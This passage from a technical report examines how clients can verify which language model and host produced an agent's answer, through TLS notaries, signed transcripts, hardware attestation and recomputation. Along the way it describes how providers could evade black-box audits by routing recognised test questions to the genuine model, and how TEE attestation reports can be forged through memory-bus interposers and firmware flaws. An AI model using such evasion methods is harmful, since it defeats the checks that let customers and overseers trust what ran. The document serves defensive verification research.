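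These figures hold only if the notaries fail independently. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) states the guarantee of such systems in terms of the number of independent corruptions. Five notaries that run the same software share its flaws, and the PageSigner flaw would have defeated all of them on the same day. A 1 per cent chance of such a shared flaw raises the risk for the 3-of-5 rule from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent. Notaries may also share a cloud provider, a hardware supplier, a funder or a government that can give them orders. If the treasurer picked the five himself, 5 per cent is not a sensible estimate of the risk for any of them.

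Language models cause an additional problem, because each notary has to witness its own session and honest notaries can therefore see different answers. Opacity's *zkTLS AVS*, a design for a network of notaries, illustrates this with a bank balance. If a customer obtains six attestations from a committee of ten and then makes a debit card purchase, the last four notaries attest to a different balance, even though all ten are honest. A hosted model's answer can change between sessions even when nothing else has, because the software draws each answer at random.

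Suppose the model outputs "Buy" with a probability of 0.3 and the members accept any answer that at least three of the five sessions return. With honest notaries, "Buy" wins only 16 per cent of the time. The rule was meant to check the agent's decision, but it replaces that decision with a vote among five samples. It also gives a single corrupt notary some influence. If one of the five always reports "Buy", the treasurer needs only two more from the other four, and the chance of a "Buy" result rises to 35 per cent. Tilting a close vote is therefore much easier than forging an answer outright, which is what the figure of 0.12 per cent measures.

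### A notary inside protected hardware

A TEE can restrict a notary's operator. The hardware measures the program it has loaded and gives the signing key only to the program the verifier expects, so the operator can't simply use the key to sign an invented session.

TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) describes how Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, moved its payment check into a TEE operated by Amazon. Peer has to confirm that a payment took place before it releases funds, and previously Peer alone held the key that signed these confirmations. Peer says the move cut the time for a check from about thirty seconds to less than one. To forge a confirmation, an attacker must now subvert Amazon's keys or its isolation, which TLSNotary considers a real improvement.

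TLSNotary, which acknowledges that it is not neutral, objects to the loss of privacy in Peer's design. Peer's software on the user's device encrypts the user's login token and sends it to the enclave, which then makes the request itself. The enclave therefore handles the token and reads the full response. A notary that only takes part in the joint calculation can run inside a TEE without seeing either. Grigor and colleagues tested this arrangement with Intel TDX. A 32-round conversation took 152.0 seconds, 12 per cent longer than the 136.1 seconds it took with the same notary without the hardware. Joint calculation is also safer when the treasurer may control the machine around the enclave. In proxy mode, he could use the session keys he holds as the client to tamper with the traffic before it reached the enclave.

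A member who pins the key of a TEE-hosted notary must still check that the key belongs to the right program. The published excerpt from VeriTrade's identity document lists a hardware type and a public key for the market-data proxy, but no measurement of its code. A measurement is only a hash, so someone has to read the source code, compile it and get the same hash to confirm which program it identifies. Peer had not yet released its source when TLSNotary wrote its post. The hardware is also open to physical attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the cost of one such attack at $1,000, so the key's safety depends on who can enter the data centre.

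### Notaries with money at stake

A notary can also deposit money that it loses if it cheats. EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* describes such penalties on EigenLayer, a staking platform where a service can set conditions for burning an operator's deposit. The penalty deters cheating only if someone can prove it, but collusion between a client and a notary leaves no trace in the record.

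Opacity addresses part of this problem by penalizing notaries that reveal their key shares to clients. Before a session, each notary publishes a hash of its share of the session key. If the client later proves that it knew the share before the session ended, the notary loses its deposit and the client receives a reward. A notary that sells its share to a cheating client therefore risks being reported by that client for the reward. Opacity acknowledges that this fails when the client and the notary are the same person, because that person has no reason to report the leak.

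For that case, Opacity's network picks a notary at random after the client has committed to the claim it wants to prove. A client who owns one of ten notaries has a 10 per cent chance of getting it on the first attempt and fails nine times on average before succeeding. A public log records each failure, so readers can reject a claim that follows repeated failures. The client also has to prove which web account it is using and may present claims about that account from only one address, so it cannot clear its record by switching to a new address.

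Committing to the answer in advance works for a bank balance, which an honest client knows before the session starts, but it works badly for a language model, because the answer does not exist yet. A treasurer who honestly committed to "Buy" would fail 70 per cent of the time with the model above, and his log would look like a cheat's. The club could instead have him commit to the request and treat the first logged session as binding, whatever the answer. That would also stop him from asking repeatedly until he gets the answer he wants. He could still forge a "Buy" on the one morning in ten when the draw gives him his own notary.

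### One notary split among several parties

A better design would have several independent parties witness the same session, as Grigor and colleagues suggest for future versions of VET. The members would then have one answer to check, and the treasurer could forge it only if all the parties colluded with him. In principle, this extends the method that the client and a single notary already use.

Many of the usual methods for joint calculation among more than two parties are too slow for a TLS handshake, because its repeated hashing would require thousands of messages back and forth. Web servers usually limit a handshake to between 8 and 30 seconds, according to TACEO's *Multiparty Notaries for zkTLS*. TACEO, which develops multi-party computation, proposes doing most of the work before the connection opens. The company estimates the time needed by multiplying published timings for one hash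 among eight parties (a client and seven notaries) by the roughly twenty hashes that TLS 1.2 needs. Over a slow network, the hashing would take about four minutes in total, but only 3.7 seconds of that would fall within the handshake. The parties would also exchange 4.6 gigabytes of data, although TACEO expects a newer version of the calculation to need much less.

One honest notary among the seven would be enough to expose cheating. But these are estimates for a system TACEO had not built. The design also protects the key exchange only against parties that follow the rules. TACEO believes that cheating at that stage would only produce wrong keys, which the server would reject, but says this needs further study before anyone deploys the system.

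TLSNotary wrote in June 2026 that a notary of this kind is "not yet practical". TACEO's figures support that judgement for an agent that calls its model every few seconds. An investment club could do the four minutes of preparation in advance, so its main obstacle is the lack of finished software that outside experts have checked.

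## Why does a genuine transcript not show which model ran?

Even with a flawless notary, the model name in a reply is only the server's own statement, which VET assumes is true. The server could have run any program before writing that name.

### Seven substitutions

The table lists seven ways a provider could depart from the full claim, y = F(W, x, r), when the advertised model would have answered "Hold".

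| Substitution | What the server does | How the club could get "Buy" |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Sends the request to a cheaper model | The cheaper model overlooks that the price has doubled in a week |
| Heavier quantisation | Stores each weight in, say, 4 bits instead of 16 | Rounding raises the probability of "Buy" from 0.30 to 0.34, and r is 0.32 |
| Skipped layers | Omits some of the stages through which the model passes its input | The probabilities shift in a similar way |
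| Truncated context | Drops the oldest part of a long request | The model never reads the club's rule about keeping a cash reserve |
| Changed hidden prompt | Adds or alters instructions ahead of the client's text | A new instruction tells the model to be decisive |
| Reduced reasoning budget | Cuts short the working that the model writes before it answers | The model answers before it has compared the price with the club's cash |
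| Cached answer | Returns a stored reply to a similar earlier request | The reply dates from before the price rose |

A smaller model and heavier quantisation change the weights, W. Skipped layers and a reduced reasoning budget change the procedure, F, while truncation and a new hidden prompt change the input, x. A cached answer skips the calculation altogether.

In every case, the server writes the advertised name into the reply and tags the reply with the genuine TLS key, so the notary signs as usual and the members' software accepts the record. Reading the reply closely would rarely reveal which model ran, because the advertised model also answers "Buy" on some mornings.

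Providers can have reasons other than fraud for substituting a model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in a Berkeley preprint, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, that an overloaded provider may send requests to a less busy variant of the model. The club would still be trading on advice from a model it had not chosen.

### Evidence from resellers

The clearest signs of substitution come from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the German research centre CISPA, examines "shadow APIs". These services sell access to well-known models, including in regions that the official provider doesn't serve, without disclosing how they obtain it. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested eight advertised models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints.

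To identify the model behind each endpoint, the researchers used LLMmap, a program that sends chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the replies most resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. When the researchers tested LLMmap on endpoints whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, but the test included only three honest endpoints.

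Zhang and colleagues caution that a match supports a suspicion about the model but doesn't prove it. Some of their mismatches are also hard to explain as fraud. At four of the 11 endpoints, the replies resembled a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap.

The largest drop in quality occurred at endpoints where LLMmap identified the model as the one advertised. On MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through each of the three shadow APIs, though LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The resellers may have run the right model with less reasoning or a different hidden prompt, or LLMmap may have been wrong, and the audit's results don't show which explanation is correct.

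A notary would solve part of this problem, because a club that lists the official endpoint in its identity document would reject a reseller's reply, but it would still accept whatever the official provider sent. The audit used the official APIs as its baseline, so it provides no evidence about whether official providers make their own substitutions.

### How much can an outsider detect?

Cai and colleagues tested several ways to audit a provider from outside. They used open models from 2024, so they could run the original and the substitute side by side. An 8-bit copy of the original was very hard to detect. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version picked the right version between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. In earlier work, the same type of classifier had told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy.

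Exam scores barely differed either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8. Asking a model to identify itself reveals its family at best, not its size or precision, and a hidden prompt can make the answer false.

A provider that expects an audit can also evade it by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, or by substituting the model at random for some requests. Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares two collections of answers. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the test flagged the provider about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest provider.

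The strongest signal came from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. To use them, the tester needs her own copy of the weights, which rules out proprietary models. A provider can also stop publishing the probabilities, and four of the 11 providers the Berkeley group surveyed in March 2025 published none.

A newer method is cheap and good at telling different models apart. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, an October preprint, exploit the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When someone asks for a random number, each model has its favourites. The tester puts five such questions to the suspect service 50 times each, and compares the tallies with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. For each question j, a chi-squared test gives a p-value, pⱼ, which is the probability of a difference at least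 this large if the two services behave identically. The method then combines the five values:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(1/2 − pⱼ)]

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, whereas one of 0.0001 adds about 3,183. If one question gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 637, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.0005. One question can therefore be enough to detect a substitute model, even if the other four provide no evidence.

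An audit of any of the four models whose costs the preprint lists costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents and reaches the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time. Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 current models as another, but none of these swaps involved a quantised copy of the advertised model. A failed audit also doesn't identify the cause, since a changed hidden prompt can make an audit fail even when the right model is running.

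The method would help the club less than these figures suggest. The trusted source is usually the official provider's own API, so an audit can expose a reseller but not a provider that gives everyone the same substitute. For an open model, a tester can run her own copy instead, as Miao and colleagues did for two models. Even then, the result applies to 250 test answers, not to the "Buy" in this morning's record. A provider that recognises the test questions can use the genuine model for them and a different model for the club's question.

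### Three systems that sign more of the record

If outsiders can't reliably detect a substitution, the parties involved could at least sign a record of what they claim to have done. Three preprints from 2026 propose ways to do this, each with a prototype and test results from its own developers.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes that a trusted issuer, such as the provider, sign each reply. The client adds a field to its request that asks for an attestation. The provider hashes the request and the reply and signs the two hashes together, so nobody can later attach the reply to a different question. Providers often send long replies in pieces, and for each piece mᵢ AEX calculates

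cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(i, mᵢ))

where H is a hash function and the starting value, c₀, depends on the request. The provider signs the last value in the chain. If someone removes, reorders or cuts off pieces, the reader's own calculation gives a different result. Companies that rewrite requests on their way to the model can sign a receipt for each change, which puts declared changes to the prompt on record.

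If the provider adopted AEX, the club could verify where a reply came from without a notary, as it could with any server that signs its own responses. Guan says explicitly that the signature doesn't prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt. If the signer is malicious, the signature proves only who signed the reply.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) propose *VCT*, a system for verifiable conversation transcripts in which the user and the provider both sign the user's whole history. The system hashes each question and answer with the model's name, its settings, the time and the hash of the previous exchange. If the user asks for a new answer to the same question, the history splits into two branches and keeps both answers. The system hashes the ends of the branches together, then combines the hashes of all the conversations into a single value for the entire account, which both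 parties sign.

A treasurer who asked twenty times could not secretly remove nineteen answers from such an account, but he could show the members only the one he liked, or open a second account. In a test with long texts, the hashes and signatures added 0.9 per cent to the stored data. The provider still enters the model's name and could enter a false one. Xing and colleagues promise that each answer is recorded faithfully, not that it is correct, and they leave evidence about the model's execution to future work. Their security analysis doesn't cover collusion between a user and a provider, who could together sign an invented history.

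*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) deals with agents that report to one another. Ghosh objects to ordinary signatures: "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie". The agent therefore holds no signing key. A separate service, the signer, records the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot change. When an agent called trader-07 tells a payment agent that it fetched the price from the exchange's website, it attaches the log entry, and the payment agent checks the entry against a pinned key. The claim counts as proven only if a party other than trader-07 reported the event, such as a gateway that made the request on its behalf. Otherwise, it counts as unproven.

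On a benchmark that Ghosh built, PCM accepted 10 of 712 false messages. All 10 cited real events that later events had superseded. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which has no way to check such claims, accepted all 712. PCM lets others trust the orchestration host less, but they must trust the signer instead, and Ghosh excludes a compromised signer from the threats PCM covers. PCM also can't prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which log entries to show, so the treasurer could still leave out his nineteen "Hold" answers.

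### What a signed record achieves

Courts already receive conversations with language models as evidence. Xing and colleagues cite *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the plaintiffs submitted complete conversations to support claims that a chatbot had caused harm. The authenticity of such records now depends on seized devices, trust in the platform's logs, or the parties' admissions. If both sides had signed a conversation at the time, neither could later alter it unnoticed or deny having confirmed it.

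A signed host name is similarly useful because it shows which operator has taken responsibility for a step and whose machine to examine when something goes wrong. If the members discover that an intruder controlled trader-07 for two weeks in March, they know which trades to review.

Signatures can also expose contradictions. In VCT, a user's phone and laptop compare the account values that the provider has signed. If the provider has shown them incompatible histories, the user can prove it to an outsider with the provider's own signatures. Similarly, if a leaked server log showed that only a small model was running on the morning of the trade, the members could use a signed reply naming the large model to prove that the provider had made a false statement.

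Signed replies would strengthen black-box audits too. Suppose a reseller signs 250 answers under the name of an expensive model, and the answers fail Miao and colleagues' test. The reseller could still blame chance or a changed setting, but it couldn't accuse the tester of inventing the answers.

### Why the suspect's signature cannot settle the matter

These uses all need further evidence to compare with the signed statement. The provider's signature alone cannot show that the computation was correct, because calculating the signature does not involve the model's weights. A provider that ran a smaller model can still produce a valid signature on the statement "The advertised model answered 'Buy'".

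Bayes's rule makes the point precisely. Let S be the event that the provider signs the statement:

odds of substitution after S = odds before S × P(S | substitution) / P(S | no substitution)

An honest provider signs every reply, and so does a dishonest one that wants to keep its customers. The probability of a signature is therefore close to 1 in either case, so seeing one does not change the odds that the provider substituted another model. A member who thought there was a 5 per cent chance of substitution before she saw the signature should still think so afterwards. But if the signed reply named the smaller model, she could reasonably believe it, since the provider gains nothing by pretending to have delivered less.

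A duty to sign might lower the 5 per cent in advance, because a provider that signs false statements has more to lose if someone exposes it. Suppose a substitution saves a provider $1 million a year and a proven lie would cost it $50 million. If the provider cares only about money, the risk deters it only when the chance of exposure is above 2 per cent a year. The Berkeley tests did badly against 8-bit copies, so a provider that quantised its model might reasonably expect its chance of exposure to stay below 2 per cent.

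Adding more detail to the signed statement doesn't by itself show which model ran. The provider could include a hash of the weights, the hidden prompt and the random seed, but a dishonest provider knows the correct values and can copy them into a false statement. The detail is still useful because it makes the claim specific enough for someone else to test.

More signatures don't help if the signers saw only the reply. The user who signs in VCT knows no more than a notary about what happened inside the provider's machines. If the members applied PCM's rule to the provider, they would treat the claim that a particular model ran as unproven as long as it rested on the provider's own report. To learn more about which model ran, they need evidence that the provider could not easily produce without running the model, or a report from something that observed or repeated the computation.

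## How far can trusted hardware vouch for the execution host?

If the provider runs its model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded. If the hardware works as designed, the provider can't extract the signing key or swap the software unnoticed, even though it owns the processor. A club member then has evidence about the inference host that doesn't rest on the provider's word.

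### Remote attestation, step by step

Engineers call the procedure *remote attestation*. AMD's version is part of SEV-SNP, a feature of its server processors that isolates a virtual machine (VM), a software computer that shares a physical one with others. It protects the VM even from the *hypervisor*, the program through which the machine's operator controls all the VMs. A session with such a VM runs in this order:

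1. The provider starts the VM. A separate security processor on the chip hashes the VM's initial memory, and the resulting hash is the *measurement*.
2. The software in the VM generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The VM asks for a report. The security processor signs one that contains the measurement, the firmware versions and a hash of the VM's new public key.
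4. The member follows the certificates from the key that signed the report up to AMD's root key. This shows her that a genuine AMD chip made the report.
5. She compares the measurement with the value she expects for the published software. If they match, she encrypts her request to the VM's public key, or accepts answers signed with its private key.

By including the VM's key, the report stops the provider from showing a genuine report from one machine and signing the answer on another.

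The member also has to check the firmware versions, because old firmware may have known flaws. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a preprint, how AMD ties the signing key to the version. In simplified form, the chip starts from a secret seed, s₂₅₅, and repeatedly calculates

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

until it reaches the number of the installed version. Nobody can run the hash function H backwards, so a thief who breaks version 9 and steals s₉ can work out the keys for versions 8 and below, but not for version 10. A member who insists on version 10 is therefore safe from the flaws it fixed. AMD (2026) lists the minimum version for several recent fixes in a security bulletin.

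A valid attestation report doesn't show where the chip is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection. None of them prevented a relay attack, in which the client checks a legitimate server but then encrypts its data to a malicious one. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems. A report therefore doesn't make the host name in the club's record more reliable. It can show that a genuine chip runs the expected code, but someone with an inventory of the data centre would have to confirm that the chip is in trader-07.

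### Extending the chain to the GPU and the weights

Large models run on GPUs, which the processor's report doesn't cover. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, protecting a VM does not necessarily protect the data it exchanges with such devices. Intel plans to close this gap for TDX, its counterpart to SEV-SNP, but has given no date. Nvidia's H100 GPU has its own confidential mode, in which the software in the VM can request a signed report from the GPU and check it before sending any data. The member relies on the measured software to perform this check.

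The hardware also attests to the weights indirectly, by measuring the software that checks them. It measures what is in memory when the VM starts, but the software usually loads the weights later because they can fill many gigabytes. The software therefore has to hash the weights itself and refuse to run if the hash differs from the model commitment.

In principle, such a chain could rule out all seven substitutions. The hash of the weights would expose a smaller model. Skipping layers, shortening the context, rounding the weights after loading them and returning a stored reply all happen in the serving software, so a member who can read the measured software and its settings can check for them. She could also check the hidden prompt if the measurement covered it. These checks work only if the measurement covers all the serving software and somebody reads that software.

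### A receipt for one answer

In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, Tsyrulnikov (2026) proposes a format for recording a single answer from a model in a TEE. It is an individual's draft, submitted to the internet standards body IETF, and the July 2026 version is still work in progress. The program in the TEE signs one receipt per request. A receipt has 16 compulsory fields and two optional ones, of which these matter most to the club:

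| Field | What it fixes | How a member can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | The model's files | Compare it with a published hash |
| Request and response hashes | The exact bytes of both | Recalculate them from the texts |
| Hash of the hardware's report | Which report belongs to the receipt | Obtain the report, verify it and hash it |
| Measurements | The software that was loaded | Compare them with those in the report |
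| Nonce (optional) | A random number supplied with the request | Only the person who supplied it can tell that it was new |
| Model name, time, sequence number, running time | What the program states about itself | No check is possible |

Tsyrulnikov calls a receipt "Evidence, not an appraisal verdict", because a faulty or dishonest program can sign false statements. Even the measurements in the receipt are copied there by the program they are supposed to identify.

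To reach a verdict, the member has to verify the hardware's report, check that it contains the key that signed the receipt, and compare the measurements. She must then decide whether software with those measurements is acceptable, and reject a chip that is in debug mode or has outdated firmware. In Intel's TDX, only the measurements that identify the platform are compulsory, so a provider could leave out those that identify the application and still pass a careless comparison.

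Even a receipt that passes all these checks doesn't prove when the model ran, because the hardware usually makes its report when the software starts, not once per answer. The request and response hashes identify two texts but don't show that the model produced one from the other. For that, the member relies on the measured program being correct. Receipts also don't show whether the treasurer has left any out. The sequence number starts again whenever the program restarts, so if he controlled the program, he could hide every "Hold" by restarting it afterward.

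Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has built a demonstration that it says performs the full set of checks only on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, another kind of TEE. On TDX, one hardware report contains the signing key, but the receipt refers to a different report. The draft does not accept this as proof that the answer came from a TEE. Cyntrisec also issued a receipt on a machine with an H100, but the receipt format covers only the processor, so the member would have to check the GPU separately.

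### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge, 2025) goes further by linking each answer to a test that the model has passed, without showing the weights to the auditor or the test questions to the provider. Both parties check the TEE's report, then send the TEE their encrypted files. The TEE hashes the model and the test, runs the test in a sandbox so that neither side's code can tamper with the measurements, and publishes a signed score. Later, a TEE that serves customers loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. With each reply, this TEE issues a fresh attestation that covers the model, prompt, reply and score.

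Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro enclaves, which have no GPU, and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the weights rounded to 4 bits, and produced 1.84 tokens per second. The same model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave produced 2.04 tokens per second, so the enclave slowed it by only a tenth. Each token still cost 2.2 times as much with the enclave, which needed a larger rented machine.

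The lack of a GPU slowed the prototype far more. An ordinary GPU running the model at 16 bits produced 202 tokens per second. The paper's introduction puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure compares the GPU with unprotected processor cores. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, but have not measured this. An investment club could tolerate even the prototype, which would take just under two minutes to produce a 200-token answer.

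The design also lets a provider audit the rounded model and then serve the 16-bit original, on the grounds that the rounded model approximates it. This weakens the guarantee. On MMLU, the rounded model scored 51.4 per cent in the enclave, while the original scored 58.9 per cent on the GPU. The two set-ups differed in context size as well as precision, but the gap is still a reason to audit the version customers use.

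### What an inspection of Venice found

Deployed services fall short of these designs. Venice, which sells access to AI models, has an encrypted tier that uses attestation to keep prompts private. Bednar inspected this tier in August 2026 and reported in a blog post, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, that attestation covers only parts of Venice's system. He knows the tier well because he wrote a program that connects users to it, but these are one developer's findings. He adds that a separate case study by Andrew Miller, who runs a dashboard that tests about twenty such providers daily, found the same.

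The user's software encrypts the prompt to a key in a TDX report. A gateway operated by the company Phala decrypts it inside a TEE and forwards it to an attested router, which sends it on to a machine with a GPU. Bednar could verify the chain as far as the router. Along the way he found several weaknesses:

- The gateway builds its code when it starts, partly from stored files, instead of running a fixed program. The measurement therefore doesn't identify exactly what ran.
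- Someone may have installed a remote login key that gives full control of the protected VM. The attestation doesn't reveal whether anyone did.
- The measured settings allow public logs and detailed error logs, which could expose fragments of failed requests.
- The gateway checks the next machine's attestation and records the result, but a failed check does not stop the request.
- The measurements cover neither the software that serves the model nor the weights.

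The unenforced check is the easiest of these to miss. A record marked "upstream attestation: failed" is accurate, but the prompt has already gone to the unverified machine by the time anyone reads it. The unmeasured weights hardly matter to a customer who only wants privacy, but they are decisive for the club, because the model's identity would still be only the provider's claim even if every other check passed. Bednar still thinks the service gives users substantially more evidence than an ordinary promise not to keep logs, and for privacy that seems right.

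### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation assumes that nobody can steal the chip's signing key or alter protected memory. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly showed that this assumption can fail on Intel's and AMD's main server platforms.

| Attack | Products affected | What the attacker needs | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Physical access | Out of scope |
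| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access | Out of scope |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software | Firmware updates, according to Shen and Qin |
| Theft of the root seed (May 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | Control of the server's software and firmware | No action needed |

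In the physical attacks, someone places a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The TEE.fail researchers used one to extract signing keys. They then forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also defeat Nvidia's GPU protection, so an attacker can run AI workloads without a TEE. A dishonest provider could use this to pass off an ordinary machine running a cheaper model as a protected one running the advertised model.

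*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board that discards some data before it reaches memory. The processor encrypts its memory but can't tell whether the contents are current, so it accepts old data as new. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX, but the effect on AMD's chips was more limited. The board costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and no simple software patch can fix the problem.

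Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protection does not extend to physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no fixes. However, AMD released firmware updates in December 2025 for another physical attack that its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also describes as out of scope. The vendors' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers. Protection with this limit is much less help to the club, because the party under suspicion may own the building that houses the server.

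Attacks that need only software are more worrying, since every operator controls the software on its own servers. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed in *FABRICKED* that a malicious operator can read and change a protected VM's memory and forge its reports. Khandelwal writes in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that a later attack, Mior, can also forge reports. Researchers have shown Mior only in laboratory tests.

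AMD can fix many such flaws with new firmware and a higher version number, which members can then require. This doesn't work against the attack in Shen and Qin's preprint, which extracts the root seed (s₂₅₅ in the formula above) from EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. Whoever has the seed can sign reports for every firmware version, including unreleased ones. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. But an attacker only needs to run the flawed firmware once, on a machine he controls, so a sensible member would accept reports from a Milan chip only if she trusts everyone who has controlled it.

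Other researchers have observed protected VMs from outside through *side channels*, such as memory access patterns or power use. In *TDXRay* and *SNPeek*, AMD responds to two toolkits for this, one aimed at Intel's chips and one at its own. AMD classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and advises programmers to write code whose timing does not depend on secret data. The toolkits leak information but don't forge reports. Someone might use them to learn of the club's "Buy" before the trade. A leak of the key that signs receipts would be worse, because the thief could then forge receipts.

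### When the exchange is worth making

Attestation moves trust from the operator to other parties, each of which could make a false record pass. The chip vendor could certify a key that doesn't belong to a real chip. A flaw in the firmware could let the operator forge reports. The author of the measured software could write a program that hashes the advertised weights but runs different ones. Whoever publishes the expected measurement could publish the measurement of a doctored program, and the member's software would accept it.

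Bednar argues that the vendor is the least of these worries, because Intel would risk its reputation and gain almost nothing by giving a small AI company the means to forge reports. This is persuasive about deliberate collusion, but less so where the vendor has its own stake. Amazon, for example, designs the Nitro hardware and also runs the data centres. The argument also does not cover an operator who steals a key without the vendor's help, which the attacks of the past year suggest is the more likely failure.

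Attestation is therefore most worthwhile when the person under suspicion can't touch the machine, where it does a lot of good for little money. Suppose the members want proof that trader-07 ran the club's published program. If the server is in the treasurer's office, a $200 circuit board might be enough for him to defeat its attestation. If he rents a protected VM from a large cloud company, he controls neither the hardware nor the hypervisor, so he would need an accomplice at the company or a flaw in the VM.

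As with a TEE-hosted notary, outsiders also need to be able to read and compile the measured software. If the provider keeps the software secret and publishes the expected measurement itself, members learn only that the running software matches the provider's published measurement. An auditor could read the software in confidence and publish the measurement, but members would then have to trust the auditor instead of the provider about what the measurement represents.

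Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on TEEs from several vendors, so that a forger has to break all of them. But this weakens secrecy, because a single broken TEE can leak the weights, so the approach suits open models better than secret ones.

Attestation is weakest when a provider serves a secret model from its own data centre, as much of the market does. That provider has physical access to the hardware, controls the hypervisor and wrote the software. Attestation would still make cheating harder and catch honest mistakes such as deploying the wrong version, but a valid report should not settle the question for a member who suspects deliberate fraud.

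## Can someone else recompute the answer and check it?

A member who has her own copy of the model's weights can check the provider without relying on its hardware. She gives the model the same prompt and sees whether it returns the same answer. This takes less computing time than any other general way to check a host. It also usually takes less than generating the original answer, because a model has to write its answer one token at a time, while a checker already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

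To recompute the answer y = F(W, x, r), the checker needs the weights W, the full prompt x (including the provider's hidden instructions) and the randomness r used in sampling. Even with all three, the checker and an honest provider can get different answers.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most of a model's numbers in *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of every addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

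Most of the numbers a language model calculates are long sums, which a GPU splits into parts and adds in parallel. The split depends on the chip, the *kernel* (the small program that does the sums) and the *batch* (the group of requests the server handles together). The club's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the provider at the time.

The differences are tiny, but sampling can magnify them. If r is 0.29995, one run may compute the probability of "Buy" as 0.3000 and answer "Buy", while another computes it as 0.2999 and answers "Hold". Solberg notes that in a longer answer, one changed token changes every later token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different texts.

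Engineers can remove the variation at its source. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in a reproducible way, and redoes any that don't match. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that controls kernels and the order of operations so tightly that a checker can just test whether two runs are equal. According to Allen and colleagues, many proof systems use whole numbers instead of floating-point arithmetic, which changes the model slightly.

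### Reproducing the rounding errors

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a preprint from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a provider doesn't have to change its software to make its outputs reproducible. He ran two common inference programs without modifying them. When he kept the GPU model, software, weight format, batch size and division of work between GPUs the same, repeated runs matched in every bit, even on different physical cards of the same model. The only exceptions came from a few kernels for integer-quantised models, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

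*IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing model providers, describes exact reproduction as infeasible. Cankaya's results suggest that this is true mainly of checkers who don't know how the original run took place. He asks the host to record five facts:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the format the host used
- how the host divided the model between GPUs
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
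- the batch size at each step
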